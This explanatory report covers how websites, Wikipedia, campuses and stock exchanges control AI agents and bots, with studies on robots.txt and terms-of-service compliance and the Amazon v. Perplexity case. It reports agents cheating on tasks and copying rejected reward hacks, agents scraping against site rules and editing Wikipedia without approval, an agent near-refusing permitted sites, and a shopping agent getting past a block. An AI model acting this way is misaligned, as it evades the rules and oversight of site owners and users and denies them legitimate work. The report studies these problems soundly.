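In each of the two stricter tests, 15 of the 47 bots never requested the file. The study covers one university website and mostly bots that gave a recognisable name, so it probably provides little evidence about agents that work inside their users' browsers.

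*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, studied software much closer to agents, the programs that fetch pages when someone asks an AI search service a question. Between September and November 2026, the researchers asked the services about pages on two websites they had built. Each page contained a secret code, so the researchers could match every answer to the visit that supplied it.

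Anthropic's program requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's program never requested the file, and Chen and colleagues found no request for it from xAI's. The file on the researchers' websites allowed all programs in, so the experiment did not test whether they would obey a ban, but a program that never reads the file could comply only by chance.

OpenAI's practice seems to have changed. In the 2025 test, ChatGPT-User requested only robots.txt itself during the complete ban, and Kim and colleagues listed OpenAI as having promised to respect the file. OpenAI now says in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person initiates its visits. Amazon says something similar about Amzn-User. A site owner who wrote a robots.txt file in early 2025 may therefore be relying on a promise that no longer covers these visits.

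All of the services also ignored busy servers' requests to come back after a stated time. xAI's program sent a median of six requests for each question, compared with one for OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and identified itself as an ordinary browser.

Outright refusal worked better. When the server answered that a page was forbidden or missing, OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs gave up after one request. xAI's sent between 4 and 14 requests, but sent them at the same time, so not all were attempts to get round the refusal. Owners who need agents to slow down or stay out should therefore use a technical control, at least for programs they can recognise.

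Even a technical control can't take back a page that an agent has already fetched. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one user's question from a copy fetched for another user, and largely ignored websites' instructions about how long to keep copies. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for half an hour to a day or more. Reusing copies also weakens the case for charging agents instead of banning them. A publisher that charges three cents a visit might be paid only once for a copy used to answer 50 people's questions, and it couldn't detect the reuse.

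### Whether agents obey terms of service

Terms of service are harder for software to follow than robots.txt because they are long legal documents with no standard format. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether agents read and act on these terms. It collected the rules of 1,895 of the most visited websites and found that 1,626 prohibited scraping, meaning automated copying of their content. It then asked agents built on six AI models from early 2026 to scrape each site's landing page.

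With no mention of rules in the request, five of the six agents went ahead almost every time. The sixth, built on Grok 4.2, held back from 11% of the prohibited sites. The researchers also tried other versions of the request, some of which pointed to the rules or supplied them. The table gives the share of prohibited sites that each agent left alone:

| Model | Given links to the rules | Given the full rules and a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
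|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |

When given links to the rules, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but it avoided only 14.2% of the prohibited sites.

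The agents' explanations suggest why they violate terms of service. Imperial and colleagues found a stated reason in 535 of 1,260 violations. In nearly 70% of those 535, the agent noted that robots.txt allowed access and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it misread the terms as permission. The researchers conclude that agents mostly fail to interpret the rules and seldom reject them outright. That seems plausible, but the agents gave no reason for more than half of the violations, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

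Owners contribute to the confusion by making their rules hard for software to find or read. Of the 1,626 sites that prohibited scraping, 1,024 did so only in their terms of service, so an agent that relied on robots.txt would have missed 63% of the bans. On about 30% of the sites, protection against unwanted traffic stopped the researchers' program from opening any page, including the terms, so they had to use an ordinary browser. Owners can't reasonably expect an agent to follow terms that it is blocked from reading.

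When nobody mentioned rules, people declined to scrape prohibited sites more often than most of the agents did. Imperial and colleagues recruited 180 participants to decide whether to press a button to scrape 15 websites. Without a reminder of the rules, participants declined on 48.9% of the prohibited sites. But they also declined on 38.9% of the sites that had no ban, so they may have been wary of scraping in general.

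A fairer measure is how much more often a person or model declines on prohibited sites than on sites without a ban. For people who received the legal warning, the gap was 65.1 − 45.8, or about 19 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6 with the full rules in the request and no warning, it was 83.6 − 8.2, or about 75 points. When a user told Claude to ignore the rules, it refused almost everything, including 98.5% of the sites without a ban, and the gap shrank to about one point. Its near-perfect score in the table is therefore not evidence that it was following the websites' rules.

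The experiment tests whether an agent notices a rule and acts on it, which matters just as much for sensible rules about payments or other people's data. The results don't show that agents harm websites, because copying one landing page is close to what any browser does, and there may be a good case for letting a user's agent open it.

Imperial and colleagues suggest that developers could build the instructions into their agents, since few users would think to paste in a website's terms. This looks like an easy improvement, but the text would have to be current. Most of the agents stopped checking the live pages once they had been given the rules, so an outdated or forged copy could mislead them.

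Owners could also write rules that are easier to follow. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a short file, similar to robots.txt, that an agent can read before it acts. A site could use it to require a person's confirmation for some actions, limit an agent to ten posts an hour or ask for "bot" at the end of an agent's account name. The paper suggests that many agents would probably comply if they had the chance. *ScrapeBench* offers some support for this, as five of the six agents did much better when the request contained the full rules and a legal warning than when it only linked to the rules. However, Qwen3 Max showed almost no change, and the file can't block agents that ignore it.

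### Differences between models

Newer models also differ in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The two highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

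Gray Swan tests how agents behave on tasks, not whether they obey a venue's rules. An agent that fakes a test result might still respect a shop's purchase limit, and one that never cheats for its user might ignore robots.txt because its developer thinks the file doesn't apply. Still, the variation in scores casts doubt on whether owners should treat all agents alike. If similar variation appears in shopping, a rule strict enough for the worst model would shut out others that need little restriction.

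To act on such scores, an owner would need to know which model an agent runs on. The IETF's signed requests identify the address behind an agent but not its model, which a developer can change without changing the address.

### When a penalty deters

Owners can't catch every breach, so they depend on penalties to discourage the rest. A penalty deters someone when

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection and punishment, *L* is the loss from being punished and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a user saves $5 worth of time by sending an agent to a shop that forbids it, and would lose an account worth $200. The threat works if the chance of losing the account is above 2.5%.

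As Kolt points out, agents don't fear losing money or freedom, so a penalty has to fall on a person or company that can change what the agent does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) suggests that publicly punishing an agent as a warning may even lead other agents to copy the breach. The paper reports 17 experiments in which a total of 20,111 agents could see one another's work. Nearly every agent copied a teammate's cheat when it was labelled "accepted", and most copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Like Gray Swan's tests, these experiments involved tasks and not venues.

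An owner's main penalties fall on different people:

| Penalty | Who loses most | Who else loses | Weakest against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a user's account | The user | The developer, slightly | Users with disposable accounts |
| Blocking a developer's agents | The developer | Every user of the product | Developers that can return under a new name |
| Suing the developer | The developer, if it loses | The owner, which has to pay lawyers | Anonymous or penniless developers |

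Closing an account takes the owner little effort, but it often punishes the person with the least control. A user may not know that the agent broke a rule, particularly if the agent itself read the terms and misunderstood them. The user can't fix the agent, only stop using it. The developer loses one customer's business at one site, which is unlikely to affect how it designs the next version.

Blocking a developer's agents puts pressure on the developer, which can fix the problem. Suppose a developer earns $1,000,000 a year from agents that shop at a marketplace, and could earn another $100,000 by ignoring one of the marketplace's rules. If a block would cost it the $1,000,000, the developer should obey the rule whenever the chance of a block is above 10%.

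The threat of a block encourages developers to follow a marketplace's rules only if those who follow them can get in. If the marketplace bans all agents, honest developers earn nothing there, so a developer who breaks the ban and gets blocked ends up no worse off than one who obeyed it. The owner can still keep agents out by technical means, but has little to threaten developers with. An owner who admits agents on clear conditions can threaten to withdraw valuable access, which gives developers a reason to sign their requests and protect their record. eBay's ban could work this way if eBay actually granted the permission its rule allows.

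A lawsuit can cost a developer much more than a block, but it is slow, and the owner must be willing to bring it. A case that costs $300,000 may make sense for Amazon but would ruin many small shops, and developers know that. The threat is also weaker when the law is unclear. If Perplexity did ignore Amazon's warnings, it may have expected to win in court, which would make *p* small even if the possible damages were large.

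### X's threat to its users

An executive at X threatened to ban anyone who experimented with OpenClaw-style access. Such a threat deters some users much more than others. Someone who has spent ten years building an audience might value the account at $2,000. If using an agent is worth $10 to that person, a 0.5% chance of a ban is enough to deter it. But someone who opened an account yesterday to post adverts can easily replace it, so the loss from a ban, *L*, is close to zero, and even certain detection would do little to deter them.

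X's threat probably deters established users most and spammers least. Established users have the most to lose, and may want an agent for something harmless, such as sorting their messages. Pattison and colleagues see such threats as a response to technical barriers becoming less effective. But to enforce the threat, X still has to detect which accounts agents are using.

Mistakes make the threat weaker as well as unfair. If people who never use an agent have a chance *q* of losing their accounts anyway, using one adds only *p* − *q* to the risk, and the condition becomes

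(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *G*

If X used the detector described above and closed accounts after a single flag, avoiding agents would offer poor protection. Over 100 visits, the risk of closure would be about 63% without an agent (*q*) and almost 100% with one (*p*), so using an agent would add only 37 percentage points. If X waited for ten flags, *q* would be almost zero for people whose false flags were independent from visit to visit. The threat of closure would then keep nearly all its deterrent effect and deter more people than closure after a single flag.

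X could also base the penalty on what an account does. Limiting how often an account may post would restrain both spammers and overactive agents. X wouldn't have to detect whether software was involved, so it couldn't mistake a person for an agent, although the limit would inconvenience the few people who post that much by hand.

### A code project run by volunteers

Open-source software projects face the same problem with less money and hardly any power to punish violators. Anyone can usually propose a change to the code, and volunteers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. Suppose a project refuses contributions from agents. To use invented numbers again, an agent can produce a proposal for ten cents, and maintainers take half an hour to review it.

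Sending 100 proposals costs a person $10, and reviewing them takes the maintainers 50 hours. A rejected proposal loses the sender only ten cents, so if an accepted one is worth $50, perhaps because it impresses employers, each attempt is worthwhile when its chance of acceptance is above 0.2%. The maintainers could therefore detect 99% of the agents' work and still receive a flood of it.

Banning the sender's account helps if the account has a history, because a contributor with years of accepted work could lose the reputation it earned. A newcomer may have almost nothing to lose. The project could narrow that difference by allowing newcomers only one open proposal at a time. They would then have to wait for a decision before trying again, so 100 attempts might take months.

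The ban on agents would be hard to enforce, because a person can submit an agent's code under their own name. Maintainers who judged by the style of the code would sometimes wrongly accuse people who had written all of it themselves. Rejected proposals also usually stay public, where other agents can read them, and Vaid's results give little reason to think that a "rejected" label would deter those agents.

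A rule about responsibility would be easier to apply. The project could require a named person to explain each change and answer questions about it, whoever or whatever wrote the code. Maintainers could check this in a short conversation, and someone who had sent 100 proposals without reading them would soon run out of time. The rule would still let in some code written by agents, but only code that a person was willing to defend. If proposals kept piling up, the project could require approval before an agent contributes, as Wikipedia does for bots. The agent's operator would then have to show that it works before it takes up much of the volunteers' time.

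## Campuses, Wikipedia and stock exchanges

Some venue owners have years of experience with automated participants. Universities have hosted delivery robots since at least 2019, Wikipedia's volunteers have run bots for most of the site's history, and trading algorithms send a large share of the orders on stock exchanges. All three kinds of venue have also had failures, which make it easier to tell which of their rules work.

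### A robot on Forbes Avenue

In August 2019 the robot company Starship Technologies announced that it would deliver food at the University of Pittsburgh (Pitt), in partnership with the university and the catering company Sodexo. Its robots, about two feet tall, began test trips that October. On 21 October one of them stopped on a kerb ramp that Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student crossing Forbes Avenue in her wheelchair, needed to get off the road. Girma (2020) quotes Ackerman's account of climbing the kerb beside the ramp "in a panic".

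Ackerman described the incident on Twitter. Pitt paused the tests less than two hours later, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Starship said its robots should have waited behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that crossing, which it corrected.

Pitt could act quickly because a single company operated all the robots. The university knew who had sent the one on Forbes Avenue, and it took the whole fleet off the pavements with one decision. A website often cannot tell who sent a misbehaving agent or stop all such agents at once.

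Pitt was slower to notice the problem. The Spoon mentions that another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, had reported a robot blocking her way earlier that month. Heather Tomko, who also uses a wheelchair, told The Pitt News that she could not get past a robot on the day of Ackerman's complaint. Starship said it had already tested its robots with disability organisations and named three, all British. Such tests can show whether a robot generally obstructs wheelchairs, but not whether its map of one Pittsburgh crossing is wrong.

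The restart was less careful than the pause. Martines (2019) reported in *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard* that Starship would meet the university, the city and a local accessibility programme in November to review the tests. But the robots came back that same Friday, according to Martines's *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus*. Pitt may have thought the corrected map was enough, but Ackerman had said she couldn't see where a robot could wait without causing the same problem. It would have been fairer to hold the meeting first.

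States, as well as universities, control campus robots. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* reports that ten states and Washington, D.C., had passed laws explicitly allowing them. A Starship executive said the company did business in those places because it didn't want to create a precedent "that you just show up and start operating". Most web agents start operating without waiting for explicit permission.

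### What a public university owes

A private landlord can usually admit or exclude robots for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A public university has less freedom, because the US Constitution restricts government bodies but mostly not private owners. The University of Pittsburgh is a borderline case, since Pennsylvania funds it but does not fully own it. In *Krynicky v. University of Pittsburgh* (1984), a federal appeals court held that the university's ties to the state were close enough for the Constitution to apply.

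Disability law adds to these duties. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 forbids public bodies to exclude disabled people from their services, and its regulations also cover services that those bodies provide through contractors. A public university therefore can't answer a complaint like Ackerman's by saying that the robot belongs to somebody else. Another part of the Act imposes similar duties on private businesses that are open to the public.

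The constitutional difference matters more when a university punishes someone. A public university generally has to tell a student the accusation and hear the student's side before suspending or expelling them, while a private landlord can tell a visitor to leave without doing either.

Universities may increasingly need such hearings because students can send AI agents into coursework systems. The argument from delegation is weakest there. A student who is allowed to take a quiz isn't allowed to have anyone else take it, since the quiz is meant to test what the student knows.

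But detectors make mistakes here too, and one could lead a university to accuse an honest student of cheating. A short conversation with the student about the work would be much better evidence than a detector's flag. Some students with disabilities may also need an agent to navigate the coursework site, so a public university should be wary of banning agents from every part of it.

### How a bot gets onto Wikipedia

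Wikipedia's volunteers make most of the rules that bots have to follow on the site. Wikipedia's bot policy sets out a path with four main steps:

1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name. The account's page has to identify the operator.
2. The operator publishes a request that states precisely what the bot will do, how often it will run and whether a person will assist it. Other editors can comment and ask questions.
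3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers, typically authorises a short trial. The operator checks the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes.
4. If the trial goes well and editors agree that the task is worth doing, the group approves the bot for that task. A completely new task usually needs a new request.

Wikipedia's bot policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence. A good driver can still get into trouble for driving without one, and having one doesn't entitle anybody to speed. Bots normally make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, and the policy asks most of them to run slowly enough for people to review their work.

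Any administrator (a volunteer with extra powers) may immediately block a bot that runs without approval or breaks the terms of its approval. The operator remains responsible for everything the bot does and must repair any damage it causes. An operator whose request for approval fails can appeal on a public noticeboard, where other editors can also ask the group to reconsider a bot it has approved.

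Wikipedia's bot policy suits bots with a narrow, predictable job, such as renaming categories. It generally forbids unsupervised bots to make changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections, because the operator can't foresee every exception. Nearly all the changes an article-writing AI agent makes depend on context, so it probably wouldn't be approved unless a person reviewed its edits.

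Part of Wikipedia's bot policy applies whether or not software was involved. Anyone who makes edits at high speed and with errors that an attentive person wouldn't make has to stop, and may lose their account if they continue. Editors can therefore enforce this rule without a bot detector.

### TomWikiAssist

In early March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and created several articles, including one on Long Bets, a site for wagers about the far future. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and raised the matter on 6 March. The account soon replied that it was an AI agent, built with Anthropic's Claude and the agent software OpenClaw. An editor blocked it as an unapproved bot.

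After the block, the agent could still write on its own discussion page, as blocked accounts normally can. When the editor who had blocked it asked about its purpose, it replied at length and named its supposed operator. It later complained there about an editor who had tried to shut it down by posting text meant to trigger Claude's safety features. According to The Wikipedian, that method worked only the first time. An administrator then removed the agent's access to the discussion page too.

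*The Interrogation* (2026), a blog post under the agent's name, TomWikiAssist, called the block itself "fair". According to the post, the operator had set a general direction, the agent had chosen the articles, and the operator hadn't reviewed the edits before they appeared. The post also argued that this arrangement doesn't fit any role in Wikipedia's rules.

That argument is only partly right. The bot policy makes the operator responsible for a bot's contributions, with no exception for operators who give vague instructions. But the editors weren't sure who the operator was, because the name had come from the agent, which might have got it wrong. Wikipedia's rules against revealing people's identities also made it risky to investigate, so the editors could stop the account but had trouble holding a person responsible.

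Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) summarizes the operator's later interview with the news site 404 Media. He called the ban an "overreaction" and said he thought the agent could fill gaps in the encyclopedia. He also admitted that he "might have suggested" the blog post, so the post is poor evidence of what the agent would have done by itself.

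On 20 March, about two weeks after the block, English Wikipedia adopted a stricter guideline. The old one only stopped editors from using AI to generate new articles from scratch, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The new one prohibits using large language models to write or rewrite article text, though editors may still use them to suggest improvements to their own writing and to help with translation. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, mentioned agents as one reason, saying that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

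The guideline makes it simpler for editors to decide what to do with an agent's text, but it doesn't help them find that text. TomWikiAssist was unusually easy to deal with because it admitted to being an agent. The day before the guideline took effect, editors reported another suspected agent, which had ignored their warnings and also lost its account. The Decoder reported that German Wikipedia adopted a broader ban on AI-generated content, and that one participant in the vote objected that "it's not enforceable" without ways of detecting such content.

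Wikipedia's leadership has not softened its position since. In June, co-founder Jimmy Wales said that AI models' fabrications were still too serious a problem to let AI edit articles directly (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

In a larger case, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, announced in October that agents it attributed to OpenAI had made unapproved edits, mostly in test areas that readers don't see. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that these agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one Wikimedia service in May. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

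An administrator can block a known bot in seconds, but the foundation's announcement came nearly five months after the outage. Its technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, was concerned about "the difficulty and effort" of tracing the activity. In *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026), she asks AI companies to at least make their agents easy for non-profit websites to identify. The bot policy already required this of anyone who wanted to edit, but it only restrains operators who know about it and choose to comply.

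Smaller venues have the same problem. The volunteer-run chat network Libera.Chat requires a bot to have permission from the people who run a channel before it joins. Agents kept arriving without permission, and several of the agents' operators wrote in to say they thought the policy didn't apply to their software, according to Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026). A plainer rule might help with these operators, since they were willing to talk.

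Oversight of Wikipedia comes mostly from inside. The foundation told Gizmodo that volunteers, not the foundation, set editorial policy, and that anyone can see every edit and discussion. Outsiders can therefore see why TomWikiAssist lost its account, which is more than most websites offer. But Wikipedia editors also judge appeals, and most of them probably share the community's dislike of AI-written text.

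### Exchanges that must control their algorithms

A stock exchange in the European Union has much less choice about how to treat automated participants. The second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied since January 2018, tells it which controls to have. Only members may trade on an exchange directly, and most of them are banks, brokers or trading firms. Article 48 of the directive makes the exchange responsible for keeping its members' algorithms from disrupting the market:

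| Duty | What the exchange has to do | Nearest equivalent on a shop's website |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Require members to test their algorithms, and give them a place to do it | A practice version of the shop, where agents can place pretend orders |
| Flagging | Make members mark orders that come from algorithms, and identify the algorithm and the person who initiated the order | Signed requests that also say which user sent the agent |
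| Limits | Reject orders above preset sizes or outside preset prices, and slow down orders when its systems are close to capacity | Purchase limits and rate limits |
| Cut-off | Halt trading when a price moves sharply, and be able to stop one client's orders without stopping the rest of the member's | Blocking one user's agent without blocking everyone who uses the same product |

More detailed EU rules under the directive require a "kill" function, which lets the exchange cancel all of a member's outstanding orders at once.

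Article 48 also makes exchanges limit how many orders a member sends for each trade that it completes. In the detailed rules, one version of this ratio is

(number of orders / number of trades) − 1

A member that sends 5,000 orders and completes 100 trades has a ratio of 49. The limit discourages algorithms from flooding an exchange with orders they almost always cancel. A shop could similarly compare an agent's page requests with its purchases and charge the heaviest users. It would have to set a generous limit, because a good shopping agent compares many products before buying one.

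Members certify that they have tested their algorithms and explain how, so an exchange doesn't have to inspect each algorithm itself. This keeps costs down, but it makes the testing duty weaker than it may sound, because the exchange relies on the member's honesty and competence. Senator Warner's draft would similarly let developers register by declaring that they comply.

MiFID II also restrains the exchange, whose membership rules must be transparent, objective and non-discriminatory. The exchange therefore can't turn away a trading firm to avoid competition from that firm's algorithm. It acts as a private regulator, but national regulators supervise it and can ask for its order data.

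### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, many US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the fall partly to one large sale. An investment company was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had programmed it to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

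If traders had exchanged 100,000 contracts in the past minute, the algorithm would try to sell 9,000 in the next. But high volume didn't mean that many people wanted to buy, because high-speed traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The algorithm responded to the extra volume by selling faster, even though there were fewer real buyers.

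An automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. That was long enough for buyers to return, and the price began to rise. A very short cut-off can therefore work, at least when the problem is machines reacting to one another.

The stock exchanges' own controls did less. A market-wide halt required the Dow Jones index to fall by 10%, but it fell by about 9%. Individual exchanges had different rules for slowing trade in a single share, so when one exchange slowed trading, orders could continue on others. Some shares briefly sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

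Like the parents' agents that emptied 40 pharmacies, traders in the flash crash of May 2010 could cause serious harm without any one of them breaking a venue's limit. American regulators responded by coordinating the venues. From June 2010, a sharp move in a share's price paused trading in that share on every US exchange, and from 2013 price bands stopped trades too far from a share's recent price. In 2012 the SEC also ordered the exchanges to build a common record of orders and trades, after investigators had taken nearly five months to publish their reconstruction of the crash.

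Websites would find it harder than stock exchanges to coordinate pauses and share records. A common pause makes sense when every exchange is trading the same share, but 40 pharmacies may have different products and customers. A shared record of purchases would also reveal far more about people's private lives than a record of share trades does.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's 2013 order against the company describes how it happened:

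1. Knight was preparing new software for routing customers' orders. A technician copied it to seven of eight servers and missed the last one.
2. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. The eighth server still had the old code, so orders that arrived there set it off.
3. The old function no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it went on sending more.
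4. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about four million trades in 154 stocks.
5. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. That spread the fault to them.

Approval and identification would not have prevented the failure at Knight, because it was an established firm and the exchanges knew whose orders they were receiving. Before the market opened, Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them.

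A larger penalty would not have made much difference either, because Knight had nothing to gain from the mistake. The $12 million it paid to settle the SEC's case was small compared with its trading loss, which left it needing a rescue from investors within days.

Stopping Knight's orders sooner would have greatly reduced its loss, which averaged about $10 million a minute. If the loss had grown evenly, a control that stopped the orders after five minutes would have kept it to about $51 million. Several American exchanges introduced kill switches in the years that followed, and EU law now requires them. A shop could build a smaller version that suspends an agent's orders once they exceed some multiple of the user's normal spending, until the user confirms them.

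Knight was already legally responsible for such a control, because since 2011 an SEC rule had required brokers with direct access to an exchange to block erroneous orders before sending them. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight. Naming a responsible firm in advance made it easy to decide who should pay, but nobody outside Knight had found the gaps in its controls before they caused a loss. In 2014 the SEC adopted further rules on testing systems and reporting failures, but they apply mainly to exchanges and similar systems, not to most brokers.

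### Four controls compared

The three kinds of venue differ most in who checks the owner:

| Control | Campus robots at Pitt | Wikipedia bots | EU stock exchanges | Ordinary website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before entry | Partnership with one company | Public request and trial for each task | Membership under published criteria, with certified testing | Usually none, or a ban on all automation |
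| Named responsible person | Starship | The operator, named on the bot's page | The member, with a flag for the algorithm and the person behind an order | Sometimes the developer, rarely the user |
| Fast cut-off | The university can stop the whole fleet | Any administrator can block a bot | Automatic limits, trading halts and a kill function | Works on agents that the site can recognise |
| Outside oversight | City, state and disability law, and constitutional limits | Little, but decisions are public | Financial regulators | Mainly courts, if somebody sues |

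An ordinary website most clearly lacks a named person responsible for each agent. At Pitt, a pedestrian could complain to Starship or the university, and an exchange always has a member to call. A website may know only which developer's software a visit came through. The TomWikiAssist case suggests that a volunteer-run site doesn't need a name just to stop an agent. It does need one to get someone to repair the damage or change the agent's instructions.

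Most websites have no approval process, and they could not just copy Wikipedia's. A Wikipedia bot may do the same job on one site for years, which justifies a few weeks of discussion, but a shopping agent may visit a shop only once. If approval took a developer one hour per shop, 10,000 shops would take about five years of full-time work. Shops would do better to accept a certificate from a shared examiner and reserve individual approval for unusually risky tasks.

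Approval also has the weakest support from these cases. Starship's tests missed a bad map, and Knight's exchange membership did not reveal the problem with its eighth server. Approval can keep out plainly unsuitable agents, but venues need a fast cut-off for faults that appear later. Websites can already block agents, and where possible they could block a single user's agent, as exchanges do with a single client's orders.

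Outside oversight is harder for a website to create on its own. Pattison and colleagues write that existing laws and terms of service give platforms and the security companies that serve them "practically unlimited discretion" to block agents. A stock exchange has strong powers to identify, limit and cut off algorithms, but it must also publish its criteria and treat members alike. A large marketplace that adopted those powers without the duties would know far more about the agents that visit it, but still wouldn't have to tell them why it blocked them.

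## What courts let owners enforce

An ordinary website faces outside oversight mainly when someone takes a dispute to court. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon asked judges to use the hacking laws to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store. Amazon has had little success so far, but the judges ruled against it on a narrow point and left owners other ways to enforce their rules.

### From a warning to a lawsuit

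The dispute began in November 2024 over an earlier Perplexity product, "Buy with Pro", which placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers might have trouble returning goods bought through somebody else's account. Amazon's lawyer says in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies had settled on terms.

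Comet, which Perplexity released the following year, worked through the customer's own account instead. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September.

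Kaba's letter followed on 31 October and gave Perplexity until the next Monday afternoon to stop presenting Comet as Google's Chrome browser, to identify its agents and to respect Amazon's decisions about them. Kaba also listed the harm Comet was supposedly doing. It might not choose the best price, it didn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery, and security researchers had found ways to hijack it. Amazon had also spent money tracing and blocking it.

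Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November under the CFAA and California's similar Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Amazon argued in its complaint that a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

Amazon's terms of service, like any contract, generally bind only those who agreed to them. The hacking laws offered Amazon an advantage because a law against unauthorised access can also apply to people who never agreed to the terms.

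### The injunction and the stay

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using its agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, according to MLex's *Amazon wins injunction against Perplexity AI in US litigation* (2026). Her order was a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the whole case. To get it, Amazon had to show that it would probably win the case, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair, that the balance of hardship favoured it and that the order would serve the public interest.

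Chesney found that Amazon met all four requirements, mainly because Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity, regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed. The law firm WSGR notes, though, that she thought it was a close question whether Amazon would win.

An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to support her. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's accounts on different social networks, and Facebook users had willingly given it their log-in details. Facebook told Power Ventures to stop and tried to block it, but the company carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could revoke the company's access despite the users' permission, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. If Perplexity was in the same position as Power Ventures, its customers' permission wouldn't protect it.

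Chesney's order apparently never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that it was due to start on 17 March, but that two appeals judges suspended it while the Ninth Circuit considered the case.

Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal statutes against competing products that their users had chosen to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, and suggested a possible one in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to Stockopedia.

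### Who "accesses" a website

The panel ruled on 4 August. To win under the part of the CFAA that it relied on, Amazon would have to prove five things, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* sets out:

- Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
- It did so without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do.
- It obtained information in this way.
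- The computer was one that the law protects, which includes any computer used in interstate commerce.
- The losses came to at least $5,000 within a year.

The judges stopped at the first. They started by asking whose computer contacts Amazon's servers when a customer uses Comet. Suppose the customer wants a water filter. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the parts communicate like this:

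1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, for example to open a particular product.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, so the company didn't enter Amazon's computers directly.

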